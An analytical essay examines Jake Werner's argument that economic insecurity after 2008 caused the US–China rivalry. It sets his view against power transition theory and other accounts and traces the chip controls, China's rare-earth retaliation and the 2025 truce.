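# Jake Werner on economic insecurity as the source of US–China rivalry

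## Who Jake Werner is and which explanations he disputes

Relations between the United States and China worsened during the 2010s and broke down from 2018, when a trade war began and soon spread into technology and diplomacy. Jake Werner, a historian of modern China, argues that the cause lies in the world economy. After the financial crisis of 2008, growth was too slow and too unequal to satisfy both countries, and households and leaders in both became insecure. On this view, reform could remove the causes of the rivalry, and a rising power and an established one need not become enemies.

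### Career and writings

Werner earned a doctorate in history at the University of Chicago, held Fulbright awards in Taiwan and Shanghai, and then became a postdoctoral fellow at Boston University's Global Development Policy Center, according to his biography on the Quincy Institute's website. He now directs the East Asia program at Quincy, a think tank founded in 2019. In a note at the end of Werner's *An Opening for a New US–China Economic Relationship* (2026), the institute says that trying to maintain American dominance by force is neither possible nor desirable, and that it wants a foreign policy of "military restraint rather than domination".

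He is also an organizer who co-founded Critical China Scholars, a network of academics who teach the public about Chinese politics, and Justice Is Global, which campaigns for changes to the global economy. The author page *Jake Werner* at Common Dreams, a news site, lists Justice Is Global as a project of the organizing network People's Action. So Werner writes as an advocate as well as a historian, and he makes most of his case in policy briefs and magazine essays meant to persuade.

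Werner developed the argument over about five years. In a 2021 Boston University working paper, *The Sources of China's Vision for Global Economic Governance*, he argued that Beijing's ideas about the world economy came from China's particular place within the liberal international order rather than from an alien tradition. He gave a short version of the thesis itself in a November 2022 essay for The Nation, *Why Did the US-China Relationship Collapse, and Can It Be Repaired?* There he argued that the decay of free-market globalization, rather than betrayal by either side, had made the two powers' interests incompatible.

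Two Quincy Institute briefs followed in September 2023. *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations* added a distinction between competing with a rival and shutting it out. *Common Good Diplomacy* added the claim that both countries are status quo powers, each with a deep interest in an open world economy and each wanting to repair the present order. Werner still concluded that direct conflict is inevitable unless the relationship changes course, according to the institute's announcement of the briefs, *Exclusion Is Driving the U.S. and China Toward War* (2023).

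*A Program for Progressive China Policy*, published by the Quincy Institute and Justice Is Global in July 2024, discussed the anxieties of ordinary Chinese and Americans alongside those of their leaders. The May 2026 policy note added a practical first step, Chinese investment in American factories under strict conditions. Two weeks later, after Donald Trump had visited Beijing, Werner (2026) put more weight on choice in *An Alternative View of What's Next After the Trump-Xi Summit*. He wrote that American leaders had "redefined" China as the main enemy to win back a public that had lost faith in them. The 2022 essay had focused on a trap that neither side built. The two emphases are compatible, but the later one assigns considerably more blame, mostly to Washington.

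### The terms of the argument

Werner uses "market-led globalization", or "neoliberal globalization", to mean the opening of trade, investment and finance from the early 1980s to 2008, guided mainly by markets and business profit. For example, an American shoe company might close a plant at home and order its shoes from a contractor in southern China. The company earns more, the contractor gets rich and shoppers pay less, but the American workers lose their jobs, and the Chinese workers who replace them have little power to bargain over pay. Werner thinks such arrangements kept the peace between the two countries for decades because business and political elites in each profited from growth in the other. They also produced steep inequality in both countries. Before globalization, he notes, the containment of the Soviet Union had held the two governments together.

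Zero-sum competition is a contest in which one side can gain only what the other loses. Two carmakers are in such a contest if their country buys exactly a million cars every year, since each extra sale by one is a lost sale for the other. If the market grows to two million, both can grow. Werner argues that the United States and China moved from something like the growing market to something like the fixed one. In *A Progressive China Policy*, a 2024 interview, he told Wilson that much of the hostility comes from a belief that the global system has no space for both countries to succeed at once.

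Werner argues that the quarrel between the two governments is real and that clearing up misunderstandings would not end it. After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali in 2022, the Chinese government declared that the world was big enough for both countries to prosper. Werner answered in The Nation that the problem was that this was untrue, and would remain so until someone lifted the limits on global growth. Taken literally, "zero-sum" is too strong, because the world economy has grown in most years since 2008. His meaning is closer to the phrase "artificial scarcity of opportunity" in the Quincy Institute's second brief of 2023, which means that there are too few good positions to go round, above all in the advanced industries that both governments want.

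Economic insecurity, Werner's central term, covers the fears of two groups. Households worry about jobs, income, and the cost of healthcare, housing and schooling. Leaders worry that growth will fail and that they will lose legitimacy as a result. Werner treats growth and legitimacy as inseparable for any ruling elite, including the Chinese Communist Party, and he finds both kinds of fear in both the United States and China.

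### Rising and ruling powers

How a government explains the rivalry affects its policy. A government that believes its rival is carrying out a plan of conquest will see every concession as helping that plan, while one that sees two frightened societies has some reason to try to reduce the fear. In his 2022 essay, Werner briefly rejected two popular explanations. The first blames individual leaders, whether an ambitious Xi or an erratic Trump, but Werner replied that the developments in question were under way before either man took power. The second blames national character, and he rejected both its anti-American form, which holds that the country loves domination, and its anti-Chinese form. He complained that both explanations cast one side as the aggressor and the other as purely defensive, which leaves no options except to capitulate or fight.

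Power transition theory is harder to dismiss because it explains conflict without blaming either side. According to the theory, war becomes likely when a rising state approaches or overtakes the dominant one. The dominant state has shaped the international order to suit itself and fears losing its place. The rising state wants more say as its strength grows and resents attempts to hold it back. Both then arm and recruit allies, and each sees the other's precautions as threats.

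Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, popularized the idea and named it the "Thucydides trap". The ancient Greek historian Thucydides attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to "the rise of Athens and the fear that this instilled in Sparta". Allison's team searched the past five hundred years for similar cases. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war.

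The mechanism is clear in a case from the 1620s, when Albrecht von Wallenstein, a general of the Hapsburg emperor, planned a Baltic fleet as a defence against Sweden, whose army had tripled in forty years to 45,000 men. The Swedish king, Gustavus Adolphus, took the fleet as proof that the Hapsburgs meant to contain him, and he invaded Germany in 1630. Spain and Portugal, one of the four peaceful cases, came close to war over Columbus's discoveries but settled the matter in 1494 by drawing a line down the Atlantic. Allison does not treat war as inevitable. The Belfer Center's page on his 2017 book, *Destined for War*, describes war as the most likely outcome and preventing it as the book's purpose.

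The theory seems to fit the present case, but the shift in power did not by itself make the two governments enemies. Doshi (2021) observes in *The long game* that for more than a century no adversary of the United States, or coalition of adversaries, had reached 60 percent of American GDP. China did so in 2014, the same year Barack Obama and Xi concluded the agreement on greenhouse gases that Werner holds up as a high point of cooperation.

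Werner and Allison both attribute the rivalry to the structure of the situation rather than to personalities, but they blame different features of it. Allison blames relative power, and if he is right, the danger grows for as long as China gains on the United States, however prosperous everyone becomes. Werner blames the shortage of growth, so in his view a broader and faster expansion of the world economy would calm the rivalry even while China caught up. Thomas Fingar and David M. Lampton, two China specialists who share few of Werner's economic concerns, raise a different objection to the rising-power model in *China's America Policy*. They consider it circular to argue that China acts like a rising power because it is one.

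### Democracy against autocracy

The Biden administration preferred to explain the rivalry by differences in political systems. In 2021 Biden described the choice as "autocracy or democracy", but his officials had a more careful version, which Werner quotes at length in Responsible Statecraft's *What Biden means when he says we're fighting 'global battle for democracy'* (2023). The 2022 National Security Strategy identified the danger as "powers that layer authoritarian governance with a revisionist foreign policy", where "revisionist" means intent on overturning the existing order. The strategy acknowledged that many non-democracies do not behave this way. It was referring to governments that prepare wars of aggression, interfere in other countries' politics, use technology and supply chains to coerce, and export an illiberal model. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, called China the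 only country with both the intent to remake the order and, increasingly, the power to do it.

This is plausible because a party that permits no opposition at home has little reason to support international rules that protect dissent. As Doshi writes, "Order abroad is often a reflection of order at home." American officials pointed to Chinese exports of surveillance equipment and to Beijing's campaign at the United Nations to give collective rights, such as a right to development, the same status as individual rights. Biden also worried that if China prospered while American democracy stagnated, other countries might lose faith in democracy.

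Werner calls the Chinese government forthrightly autocratic, says its abuses rise to the level of crimes against humanity, and agrees that Beijing wants to end the dominance of liberal values in international rhetoric. But he argues that countries do not line up as the theory predicts. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates do several of the things on the administration's list and remain American partners, while many poor democracies side with Beijing on the right to development.

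He also explains why the theory caught on. In his view, officials in Washington had tied American military power, free markets and liberal democracy into a single package. That package had suffered one defeat after another since 2001, and China came to stand for all of them, including the many in which it had played little part. This may well be true, but it concerns the motives of the people who hold the theory, who could be right about Beijing even if they are acting out of fear.

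### A plan to displace American power

Rush Doshi offers the most detailed case against Werner. A former Brookings Institution fellow, he joined the National Security Council staff under Biden, as Mastro notes in her review, *China's Grand Strategy*. Doshi asks whether China has a grand strategy, meaning a theory of how to reach its goals that its leaders hold deliberately and carry out through coordinated military, economic and political policy. He thinks most great powers have none. To find out whether China does, he built a database of Communist Party documents, including memoirs and senior officials' daily records, and traced the Party's authoritative formulas through them over time. He admits that no single document lays out the strategy.

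On Doshi's account a leading power keeps its place by coercion, by inducements and by legitimacy. A challenger that wants to displace it without a war first blunts those forms of control and then builds its own. He dates the Chinese sequence as follows:

- From 1989 to 2008, after the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse had raised Beijing's sense of threat, China quietly blunted American power in Asia.
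- From 2008 to 2016, after the financial crisis had made the United States look weaker, China built the foundations of regional dominance.
- Since then, after Brexit, Trump's first election and the coronavirus pandemic, China has pursued both aims worldwide, with 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, as the target date for "national rejuvenation".

If this is right, Beijing was working against American power two decades before growth stalled, and economic reform would leave the intention in place.

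Werner takes the book seriously. In a note to the first brief of 2023, he says that it surveys the tensions of the globalization years "ably though one-sidedly". He sees a looser mix of aims among Chinese leaders, who want growth, the survival of Party rule, higher international standing and less exposure to foreign pressure, and who also have a historical mission that they have defined only vaguely. In the brief he says that scholars dispute claims about a Chinese drive for dominance. The notes to a podcast episode with him, the Quincy Institute's *China Bad?*, go further and call the idea that Beijing wants to replace the United States as global military hegemon a "myth". The brief's wording is safer, because Doshi's documents need a more specific answer than calling the idea a myth.

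Doshi and Werner both reject the view that Xi's personality explains Chinese assertiveness, and both treat the 2008 crisis as a turning point, but they disagree about how Chinese leaders felt when it struck. Doshi thinks they saw American weakness and became bolder. Werner thinks the crisis alarmed them because it wrecked the export markets that China's growth, and so their legitimacy, depended on. Fingar and Lampton find some of both, with Chinese leaders feeling more vulnerable to an America bent on thwarting them but also encouraged by its economic troubles and political gridlock.

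## How stagnation and insecurity turn into rivalry

Werner traces a chain of causes from faltering growth to open hostility, and it depends on whether the 2008 crisis emboldened Chinese leaders or frightened them. He works as an interpretive historian, and his briefs cite economists and China specialists but contain no statistical test of any link in the chain. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from researchers who were measuring other things.

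### Two shared projects and their weakness

In Werner's view, two powers that distrust each other can still compete peacefully if both want some larger project to succeed. From Richard Nixon's opening to Beijing in 1971 until the end of the Cold War, that project was containing the Soviet Union. He explains in the first Quincy Institute brief of 2023 that market-led globalization developed within this project from the early 1980s, so the two governments already had another reason to get along when the Soviet Union collapsed.

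The political scientist John Mearsheimer thinks that great powers compete for power whatever their political systems, and that Washington should have begun to contain China in the 1990s. As Damage's *Contemporary US-China Relations* points out, he has trouble explaining why Washington waited two decades. Werner can answer that elites in both countries were benefiting from the arrangement.

It nevertheless produced narrower growth than it promised, which Werner blames on two imbalances. The first is between workers and business. If a factory doubles its output while wages barely rise, its workers cannot buy the extra goods and the owner has to find customers elsewhere. When factories everywhere do this, they compete for the same customers. The second is between rich and poor countries. Werner argues in the 2024 Quincy Institute brief that investors seeking quick returns put their money into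 places that are already prosperous, so people in poorer places never earn enough to become customers either.

*China's Moment of Weakness*, an essay from the research firm Rhodium Group, treats China's slowdown as a strategic opportunity for the United States, but it supports the point about wages and demand by describing a similar mechanism. China ran a record trade surplus of $1.2 trillion in 2025, largely because weak demand at home pushed its excess production onto foreign markets at lower prices.

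The point about poor countries is harder to reconcile with China's own history. China was poor in 1980, and foreign investment helped make it an industrial power. Werner calls this success "unmatched" and treats it as an exception, but it is a large exception, since China has more than a billion people.

### How much growth slowed

When the crisis cut spending in the rich countries, workers in the United States and China earned too little to make up the difference. Companies from both countries then competed for the remaining customers.

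The growth figures support a milder version of this story. According to national accounts, the American economy grew about 3 percent a year between 1990 and 2007 and a little over 2 percent a year in the 2010s. China's annual growth rate halved, from 10 percent in 2009–2012 to around 5 percent, according to China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around "Peak China" is a Bad Bet*. American growth slowed but didn't stop, and China was still growing very fast in the four years after the crisis. Werner also told Wilson that the world has "much lower levels" of trade and foreign investment than in the 1990s. Trade grows more slowly now than it did then, but it makes up a larger share of world output.

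Given totals like these, Werner's argument has to depend largely on who received the gains and how precarious the growth seemed to the people in charge. Armstrong and Quah (2026) also question the term "zero-sum", because somebody always wins a zero-sum game, whereas every party loses in many present disputes. They accept that people may increasingly see the world in zero-sum terms, and that perception is probably enough for Werner's argument.

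### Lost jobs and American fears

The American recovery produced few good jobs and concentrated wealth further, while China kept advancing with a much larger stimulus and an active industrial policy. In July 2010 Barack Obama warned that "we can't stand by as we let China race ahead" in clean energy and the "industries of the future". In the 2024 Quincy Institute brief, Werner cites the remark as an example of American leaders' new fear that Chinese companies would capture the sectors that would produce the next good jobs and profits.

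The sociologist Ho-fung Hung gives companies a larger role than Werner does. Werner cites Hung's *Clash of Empires* (2022) in the first Quincy Institute brief of 2023, where he says that Chinese businesses had begun to challenge American ones more directly. Hung argues that American corporations lobbied for good relations while China was a source of cheap labour and new customers, but lost their enthusiasm once Chinese firms with state support took business from them. In earlier work Hung had attributed China's gains to its integration into the existing economic order, so he and Werner both see a falling-out between partners in one system. But Hung's explanation doesn't depend on a stagnant world economy, because Chinese firms that learn to make what American firms make will compete with them in a booming market too, though perhaps less bitterly.

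American corporations had been closing plants at home for decades, but voters remembered the closures that came after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and they blamed China for changes that no single actor had caused. In his May 2026 essay, Werner adds that the politicians and executives who had sent the jobs abroad were happy to let xenophobia shield them from blame.

Overholt (2023), in *Development and security in the twenty-first century*, agrees that American politicians blamed China for a domestic problem but disputes what the problem was. Overholt, a China specialist at Harvard, thinks automation eliminates most factory work, as combine harvesters once eliminated farm work. He attributes only one in six or seven lost manufacturing jobs to globalization, and a large part of those to Chinese competition. In his view, politicians who blame "neo-liberalism" are avoiding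 the problem as much as those who blame China.

The economists he cites disagree. David Autor and colleagues found that communities often could not cope when factories left for China. Zhi Wang and colleagues found that cheap Chinese components helped other American firms expand enough that trade with China raised employment overall. Overholt sides with Wang and points to the steady decline in manufacturing's share of American employment since 1947. The decline is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the share can fall at the same pace whether factories are laying people off or other employers are hiring. Both sets of findings can also be true, since employment can rise nationally while towns that lost their factories struggle.

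Werner needs evidence that such losses turned people against China in particular. The obvious test is to compare opinion, or votes in Congress, before and after 2001 in districts that faced heavy Chinese competition and districts that did not. Neither he nor Overholt attempts it. The evidence for this link is therefore limited to timing and what politicians said, which makes the link plausible but leaves its strength unknown.

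### China's property boom and the turn to technology

Chinese leaders had planned to continue gradual market reforms. When exports to rich countries stagnated after 2008, they dropped those plans and inflated a huge property bubble, although they feared it might burst. Economic growth, government revenue and families' retirement savings all came to depend on it. According to China Leadership Monitor, 70 percent of China's private wealth is in property. Well-connected people took most of the gains and flaunted them, which fed popular resentment. In 2015, the financial system came close to a serious crisis.

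China's leadership wanted to deflate the bubble slowly, but to do that it needed another source of growth. Werner says it chose high technology, as Washington had, along with a modest reduction in inequality so that households would spend more. Both governments care so much about the same few industries because each sees them as a way out of its problems at home.

The dates fit better if the break in China came in the mid-2010s. *China's Overinvestment and International Trade Conflicts* places the end of the investment boom around 2014 and argues that the leftover factory capacity weakened Beijing's position in its trade conflict with Washington. Ideas changed less than the economy did. In *Chinese Views on Global Governance Since 2008–9*, Swaine finds much continuity across the crisis years in what Chinese officials and commentators wanted from the international order, and he regards their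 proposals as adjustments to it. His findings support Werner's claim that China is a status quo power but undermine the idea that 2008 changed everything.

Overholt poses a more serious challenge. Werner mostly treats the slowdown as the cause of Chinese leaders' insecurity, but in Overholt's account their insecurity helped cause the slowdown. He thinks China's troubles come from its success, which turned a simple economy into one with tens of millions of companies and many organized interests. When South Korea and Taiwan reached the same stage in the 1980s, they loosened control over both markets and politics, but Beijing tightened it. This left private firms short of credit and frightened officials into inaction, and productivity growth fell by about two-thirds.

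The two could well reinforce each other, and an earlier Carnegie Endowment account (2019) includes elements of both. It traces Chinese assertiveness partly to the need for advanced technology to escape the "middle-income trap", in which a country becomes too expensive for low-cost manufacturing before it can compete in more advanced industries. But it also lists the fear Party leaders felt when communist governments fell in Europe and autocrats fell in the Middle East, which a better-managed world economy would do little to ease.

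### How the conflict came to feed itself

A security dilemma is a spiral in which steps that one side means as defence look like threats to the other. Werner finds several examples in Chinese policy. Beijing saw its moves in the South China Sea as insurance against an American attempt to cut off its trade. The Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of overseas construction, gave China an outlet for its surplus production. Anxious Americans saw both as bids for dominance. Many in Beijing saw Obama's "pivot to Asia", a shift of American attention and forces towards the region, as a threat, although Werner thinks it posed no immediate danger to China.

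Rivalry can block even safety measures. Werner told Wilson that Washington wanted a system for managing crises such as collisions between ships or aircraft, and that Beijing resisted because it suspected the Americans of wanting to take risks without facing the consequences. China proposed talks among the nuclear powers about a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and as far as Werner knew, the United States had not replied.

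Securitization, the habit of treating more and more economic and social questions as matters of national security, makes such suspicion routine. In the first Quincy Institute brief of 2023, Werner discusses a study of Chinese pressure on Japan by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. Its examples included purchases of forest land on the island of Hokkaido, with no evidence that the Chinese government was behind them. On the Chinese side, he points to a 2023 meeting of the Party's National Security Commission, which in some ways put security above development. The Party publicized the meeting, which it rarely does.

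Werner thinks that the habit began with leaders' fears for their own legitimacy after 2008 and only later became part of the quarrel between the two countries. Officials, think tanks and legislators in Washington then gained a stake in it, because they could advance their careers by proposing new restrictions on China. In his policy note, Werner (2026) complains that officials once imposed restrictions as a last resort but now impose them without first trying other ways to reduce a risk.

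Werner also suggests that leaders stirred up the rivalry to recover their authority. Van Jackson and Michael Brenes make a similar case in *The Rivalry Peril*, the subject of the Quincy Institute's *Book Talk* with Werner. Werner's evidence includes a 2019 essay by Jake Sullivan, later Biden's national security adviser, who was distressed that students had come to doubt America's special role in the world. This evidence shows that the elite was anxious, but not that anyone chose rivalry with China as a remedy, because people who sincerely feared Beijing would have written much the same things.

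The economist Neil Shearing reverses cause and effect. In a passage quoted in Al Majalla's *There's no need to fear China's economy*, he writes that the era of intense globalization ended mainly because China became a strategic rival. He has a good case for the years after 2018, because tariffs and restrictions did break up markets, but they cannot explain a slowdown that began a decade earlier.

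### What happened when China stopped catching up

For most of the 2010s, Werner's account and power transition theory both predicted rivalry, because growth was disappointing and China was gaining on the United States. After 2021 growth was still disappointing, but China was losing ground. *China's Moment of Weakness* reports that China's share of world output fell from a peak of 18.5 percent in 2021 to 16.7 percent on Beijing's latest figures, and that the true level is probably closer to 15. The American share rose from 24 to about 26 percent. Relative to the American economy, China's therefore fell from 77 percent to 64 percent, or to 58 percent on the lower estimate.

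These shares compare economies at market exchange rates, so a weaker yuan or falling Chinese prices reduces China's share even if its factories produce more. Tooze (2025) notes in *Whither China?* that China has the world's largest economy, with about 20 percent of output, when economies are measured by what money buys in each country. That measure may well be the better guide for fuel, ships and soldiers' pay. The change in direction at market rates is still large.

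Relations did not improve as the gap widened, though they should have if danger depends on how fast the challenger is closing in. Beijing broke off negotiations in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Werner thinks the economic warfare of 2025 could easily have ended in a permanent break.

Defenders of power transition theory reply that leaders may take years to notice a change in trend, and that China's military continued to gain on American forces in Asia even as its economy fell back. In *Peak China*, Agee (2025) applies the theory to a China that has stopped rising, and still finds reasons to worry. But if the theory predicts danger both when the challenger gains and when it falls back, it does little to distinguish the two situations.

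Werner's account explains these years better, because China's economic troubles deepened as relations worsened. It fits the United States less well. The American economy was pulling ahead, yet hostility to China remained one of the few points on which Democrats and Republicans agreed. To explain that hostility, Werner has to rely on insecurity within American society or the momentum of securitized policy, rather than on national growth.

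Weakness has not always made Beijing more combative. *China's Moment of Weakness* argues that China now depends entirely on exports for growth, and that its need to keep foreign markets open explains much of its recent diplomacy with Trump and European leaders. That would also help explain why tension eased in 2026 although the Chinese economy had not recovered. This explanation fits Werner's claim that China needs an open world economy, but it means insecurity can produce caution as well as hostility.

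### Brands and Beckley on a declining China

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley, two American scholars of international politics, start from the same slowdown and reach a much darker conclusion. According to Hidden Forces' *Peaking China*, their book *Danger Zone* (2022) argues that China is strong enough to challenge the existing order by force but is losing confidence that its position will improve with time. A government that expects to be weaker in ten years has a reason to take what it wants now. In a 2023 debate hosted by Open to Debate, Beckley called the evidence that China's power had peaked "overwhelming" and cited its shrinking population, slowing economy and growing number of hostile rivals.

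He told Lawfare that diplomacy is not enough without a clear balance of power that deters both sides from using force. The Quincy Institute's *Is U.S.–China Conflict Inevitable?* set him directly against Werner.

Werner and Beckley disagree about what a frightened government does when its prospects improve. Werner expects it to relax, because it no longer has to fight for its share. Beckley's position implies that it might use its new wealth to become a stronger opponent. Yet his theory is also a warning for hawks, because if declining prospects make Beijing reckless, measures that depress the Chinese economy further should increase the danger, at least until deterrence is secure. Werner wants some deterrence too. In the 2024 Quincy Institute brief, he proposes that the United States help its allies build up coastal and air defences while offering Beijing more reasons to prefer peace.

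China Leadership Monitor lists many of the same Chinese troubles but advises Washington against basing its policy on them. That seems sensible, since forecasts of China's collapse and of its supremacy both have a poor record.

### Taiwan, arms and choices in Beijing

Taiwan is the most likely cause of a war, and the dispute over it began in 1949. Economic growth, however fast, will not settle who governs the island. Werner replies that Beijing calibrates its pressure to avoid a conflict and has not fought a war since 1979, and he blames much of the recent danger on provocations by both sides. He presents his military proposals as a way to gain time for economic reform. These factors affect how dangerous the dispute is at a given moment, but they do not resolve it.

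China's military growth is a more awkward problem for Werner's argument. He notes that China's military spending has stayed stable as a share of its economy for decades and that the United States spends about three times as much. On his account, rapid economic growth paid for the new ships and missiles. Faster growth in future would pay for more of them, and China's neighbours might not feel safer beside a larger Chinese navy, even if they were richer. To address this, Werner proposes arms control and a regional security agreement, which would have to take effect at about the same time as the prosperity.

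In the second Quincy Institute brief of 2023, Werner concedes that Xi abandoned his predecessors' greater tolerance of criticism and that suppressing Hong Kong's democracy movement further alienated Taiwan. He adds that Beijing used economic pressure against South Korea, Australia and Lithuania, and that subjecting foreign investors to its security policy undermined a business constituency that had once steadied relations with Washington.

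*China's Brute Force Economics* (2022) goes further in its criticism, arguing that the Party's pursuit of dominance in strategic industries turned trade and technology into zero-sum games. Werner sees some of the practices involved, such as pressing foreign companies to hand over technology, as a developing country's rational response to a world economy that blocks its growth. But other developing countries faced the same obstacles and lacked China's market and bargaining power, so the obstacles alone cannot explain what Beijing did.

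### Rivals who were both growing

Growth and friendship between countries have not always gone together. The United States and the Soviet Union both grew fast in the 1950s but were bitter enemies, while Washington and Beijing drew together in the 1970s, when the American economy was in poor shape. Werner's briefs do not discuss the early Cold War from this angle, but they suggest an explanation. The Americans and the Soviets had lost their common enemy in 1945 and had little trade to replace it, whereas Nixon and Mao had found a common enemy in the Soviet Union. On this reading, the shared project matters more than the growth rate, and growth matters mainly because the second project promised it.

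Britain and Germany before 1914 are a harder case, because they traded heavily in an expanding world economy and went to war anyway. In the Lawfare discussion with Beckley, the historian Odd Arne Westad attributed the war to their failure to separate the issues on which they clashed. That failure resembles Werner's description of securitized thinking, but no long slump set it off.

Economic insecurity may explain why the quarrel broke out when it did and why it became so bitter, but Werner needs the balance of power to explain why American anger settled on China. Slow growth after 2008 affected most of the rich world, and Germany ran large trade surpluses without becoming an enemy. Werner argues that only China is both strong enough to limit American freedom of action and clearly independent of American control. He told Wilson that one significant motive for hostility is the sense that "China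 is taking our power away", and in the second Quincy Institute brief of 2023 he lists the end of American hegemony as a source of tension separate from slow growth. That motive also fits Allison's account.

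## From insecurity to the technology race and AI

Advanced technology promises both growth and power, so fears about jobs and international rank draw the two governments towards the same few industries. In the first Quincy Institute brief of 2023, Werner argues that rivalry in these industries doesn't have to be dangerous, and that the danger depends on whether each side tries to beat the other or shut it out.

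### Competition and exclusion

Joe Biden told Congress in 2023, "We seek competition, not conflict." Werner complains that Washington used "competition" for every hostile measure it took against China, and he proposes a narrower meaning. Two sides compete when they meet in a shared space, such as a sport or a market, and the loser can try again. If one side tries to stop the other from taking part, Werner calls that exclusion.

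Werner's example of healthy competition is Coke and Pepsi, and his example of unhealthy competition is the war between Mexico's Sinaloa and Jalisco drug cartels. He asks why some rivals accept limits while others turn to violence, and he thinks it merely restates the question to say that soft-drink companies respect rules and gangsters don't. In his view, healthy competition needs an arrangement outside the competitors that sets ground rules and serves a common good, meaning a shared project that benefits both. The common good gives each competitor a reason to keep the rules and lets each see that the other has one too, so neither feels it must strike first.

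Werner considers the common good the more important condition, but his comparison of Coke and Pepsi with cartels hardly shows that. A cartel can't go to court over a stolen shipment the way Coke can sue Pepsi, and this difference alone might explain the violence. The United States and China have no court above them either, yet they kept the peace for decades while sharing a project, which is better evidence for his view.

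Werner thinks excluding a country risks conflict when that country is strong and wants to stay in. A country can safely shut out a much weaker one, or one that no longer wants to take part.

### Huawei and the chip controls

In 2023 Mike Gallagher, who led the House committee on China, wanted the US to cut ties of every kind with the country. Biden's officials thought this would cause a war and preferred to keep China out of selected technologies and markets. Werner regards even this narrower approach as highly destabilizing, because it targeted the industries that both countries were counting on for future growth.

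The policy began with Huawei, a maker of phones and telecommunications equipment that many Chinese saw as proof that their country could succeed in the world economy. By 2010 the Obama administration was looking for legal grounds to act against the company. Donald Trump largely banned it from the American market, pressed allies to do the same, and late in his first term restricted its purchases of chips and software. Huawei's smartphone sales fell by 80 percent between 2020 and 2021.

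Biden then applied the method to a whole industry. His export controls cut Chinese businesses off from advanced chips and forbade Americans to help any Chinese company make them. Japan and the Netherlands, which produce much of the necessary machinery, joined in. Werner stresses that the limit did not rise as the technology improved. If the best chips doubled in speed every two years, a buyer held to today's level would have chips half as fast as the best after two years and a quarter as fast after four. He concludes that Washington wanted to keep China in "permanent subordination", though he rejects Xi Jinping's charge that it wanted to suppress China completely.

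The administration called the controls a narrow security measure. It may have been sincere, since a control with a military purpose can still close off an industry when the same chips help design both weapons and cars. But Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, described a broader aim in 2021 when she said Washington needed Europe's help to "slow down China's rate of innovation".

Chinese leaders saw high technology as the way out of dependence on the property bubble, so the controls threatened growth directly. The controls also threatened the Communist Party's two main claims to rule, that it freed China from foreign domination and brought development. Countries that had once dominated China were now working together to hold its industry back. Beijing therefore had strong reasons to make its own chips, even at great cost, and to find ways of hurting the United States in return.

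Werner also expected the controls to keep growing, because every restriction leaves gaps. He compared the process to an empire that conquers land to protect its border and then has a new border to protect. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, produced a weaker chip called the H20 that stayed within the limits, and Washington later restricted it too. Blacklisted Chinese companies could buy through subsidiaries that were not on the list, so in September 2025 the Trump administration extended the restrictions to those subsidiaries.

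### China's retaliation and the 2025 truce

When Werner's brief appeared in September 2023, China had retaliated only mildly. It had limited exports of two minor metals used in chips, partly shut the American chipmaker Micron out of its market, and withheld approval for a merger Intel had planned. Werner predicted that China would respond more combatively and start excluding others in turn.

It did so within two years. In an October 2025 Bluesky post, Werner wrote that China had "put the gun on the table" in December 2024, after Biden ignored a warning from Xi. When Trump raised tariffs in February 2025, Beijing required export licences for five minerals used in weapons, chips and clean energy, and opened an antitrust investigation of Google, according to a timeline from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025).

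The more effective weapon was rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. China mines 60 to 70 percent of the world's supply, according to FEE's *The Chips-for-Rare-Earths Truce* (2025). Two of these metals, dysprosium and terbium, keep magnets working at high temperatures, and the Prospect Foundation, a research institute in Taiwan, notes that F-35 fighters need such magnets for their flight controls. On 4 April 2025 Beijing put export controls on seven rare earths. American manufacturers began to shut down operations for lack of them, according to *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

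The April controls only weakly support Werner's forecast, because China imposed them in response to Trump's tariffs, not the chip policy. The October restrictions fit the forecast better. Quartz's *There's a fragile trade war truce* describes them as punishment for American chip restrictions, and they came soon after the rule on subsidiaries.

Escalation then stopped, which Werner's brief had not led readers to expect. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed a one-year truce. Beijing suspended the October restrictions, and Washington put off what The Wire China (2025) calls "a major export control expansion". Washington had already lifted its limits on the H20. By May 2026 Trump was relaxing some other controls, and a speaker in ChinaTalk's *The Stalemate Summit* thought Chinese leverage had put the United States "on the back foot". The leaders' September 2026 summit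 left technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). American chip policy has thus become negotiable, whereas Biden's officials had often told Beijing that the controls were not, according to CSIS's *London Calling*.

In 2023 Werner wrote that only "a mutually acknowledged common good" could keep intense competition in balance. In 2025 each side's power to hurt the other halted the escalation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the result an "equilibrium" in an interview. Werner, in his Bluesky post, thought the interview positive overall, though he blamed the Trump team's overconfidence for forcing China "to go further". Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026. So a balance of threats can calm the rivalry for at least a year without any shared project.

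This restraint may not last much longer. The Prospect Foundation notes that the pause gives the United States and its allies time to find other sources of rare earths, and gives Huawei and other Chinese developers time to stockpile chips and find ways around the controls. As each side becomes less vulnerable to the other, it has less reason for restraint. Werner also does not want Washington to drop controls simply because American companies would profit. In his May 2026 essay, he criticizes Trump for taking Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other tycoons to Beijing because, in Werner's view, a peace built on elite profits produced the popular anger in the first place.

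### What Werner has said about AI

Werner has said little directly about AI. None of the nine essays The Nation lists under his name from October 2022 to May 2026 has AI in its title. His clearest remarks come from a March 2025 visit to Beijing for a dialogue between the Carter Center and a Chinese research academy. He told China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, that it was "very important" for the two leading countries to work together on AI's potential problems. Dang (2025), in *Quincy researcher*, also reports that he said Chinese people have a right to pursue growth through better technology, that the United States should make more room for it, and that the world needs a common framework to reduce AI's threats to humanity and to employment.

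The newspaper had an obvious interest in featuring an American who wanted more room for Chinese technology, and it directly quotes only his remark about working together. But the other views it attributes to him are consistent with his other writing.

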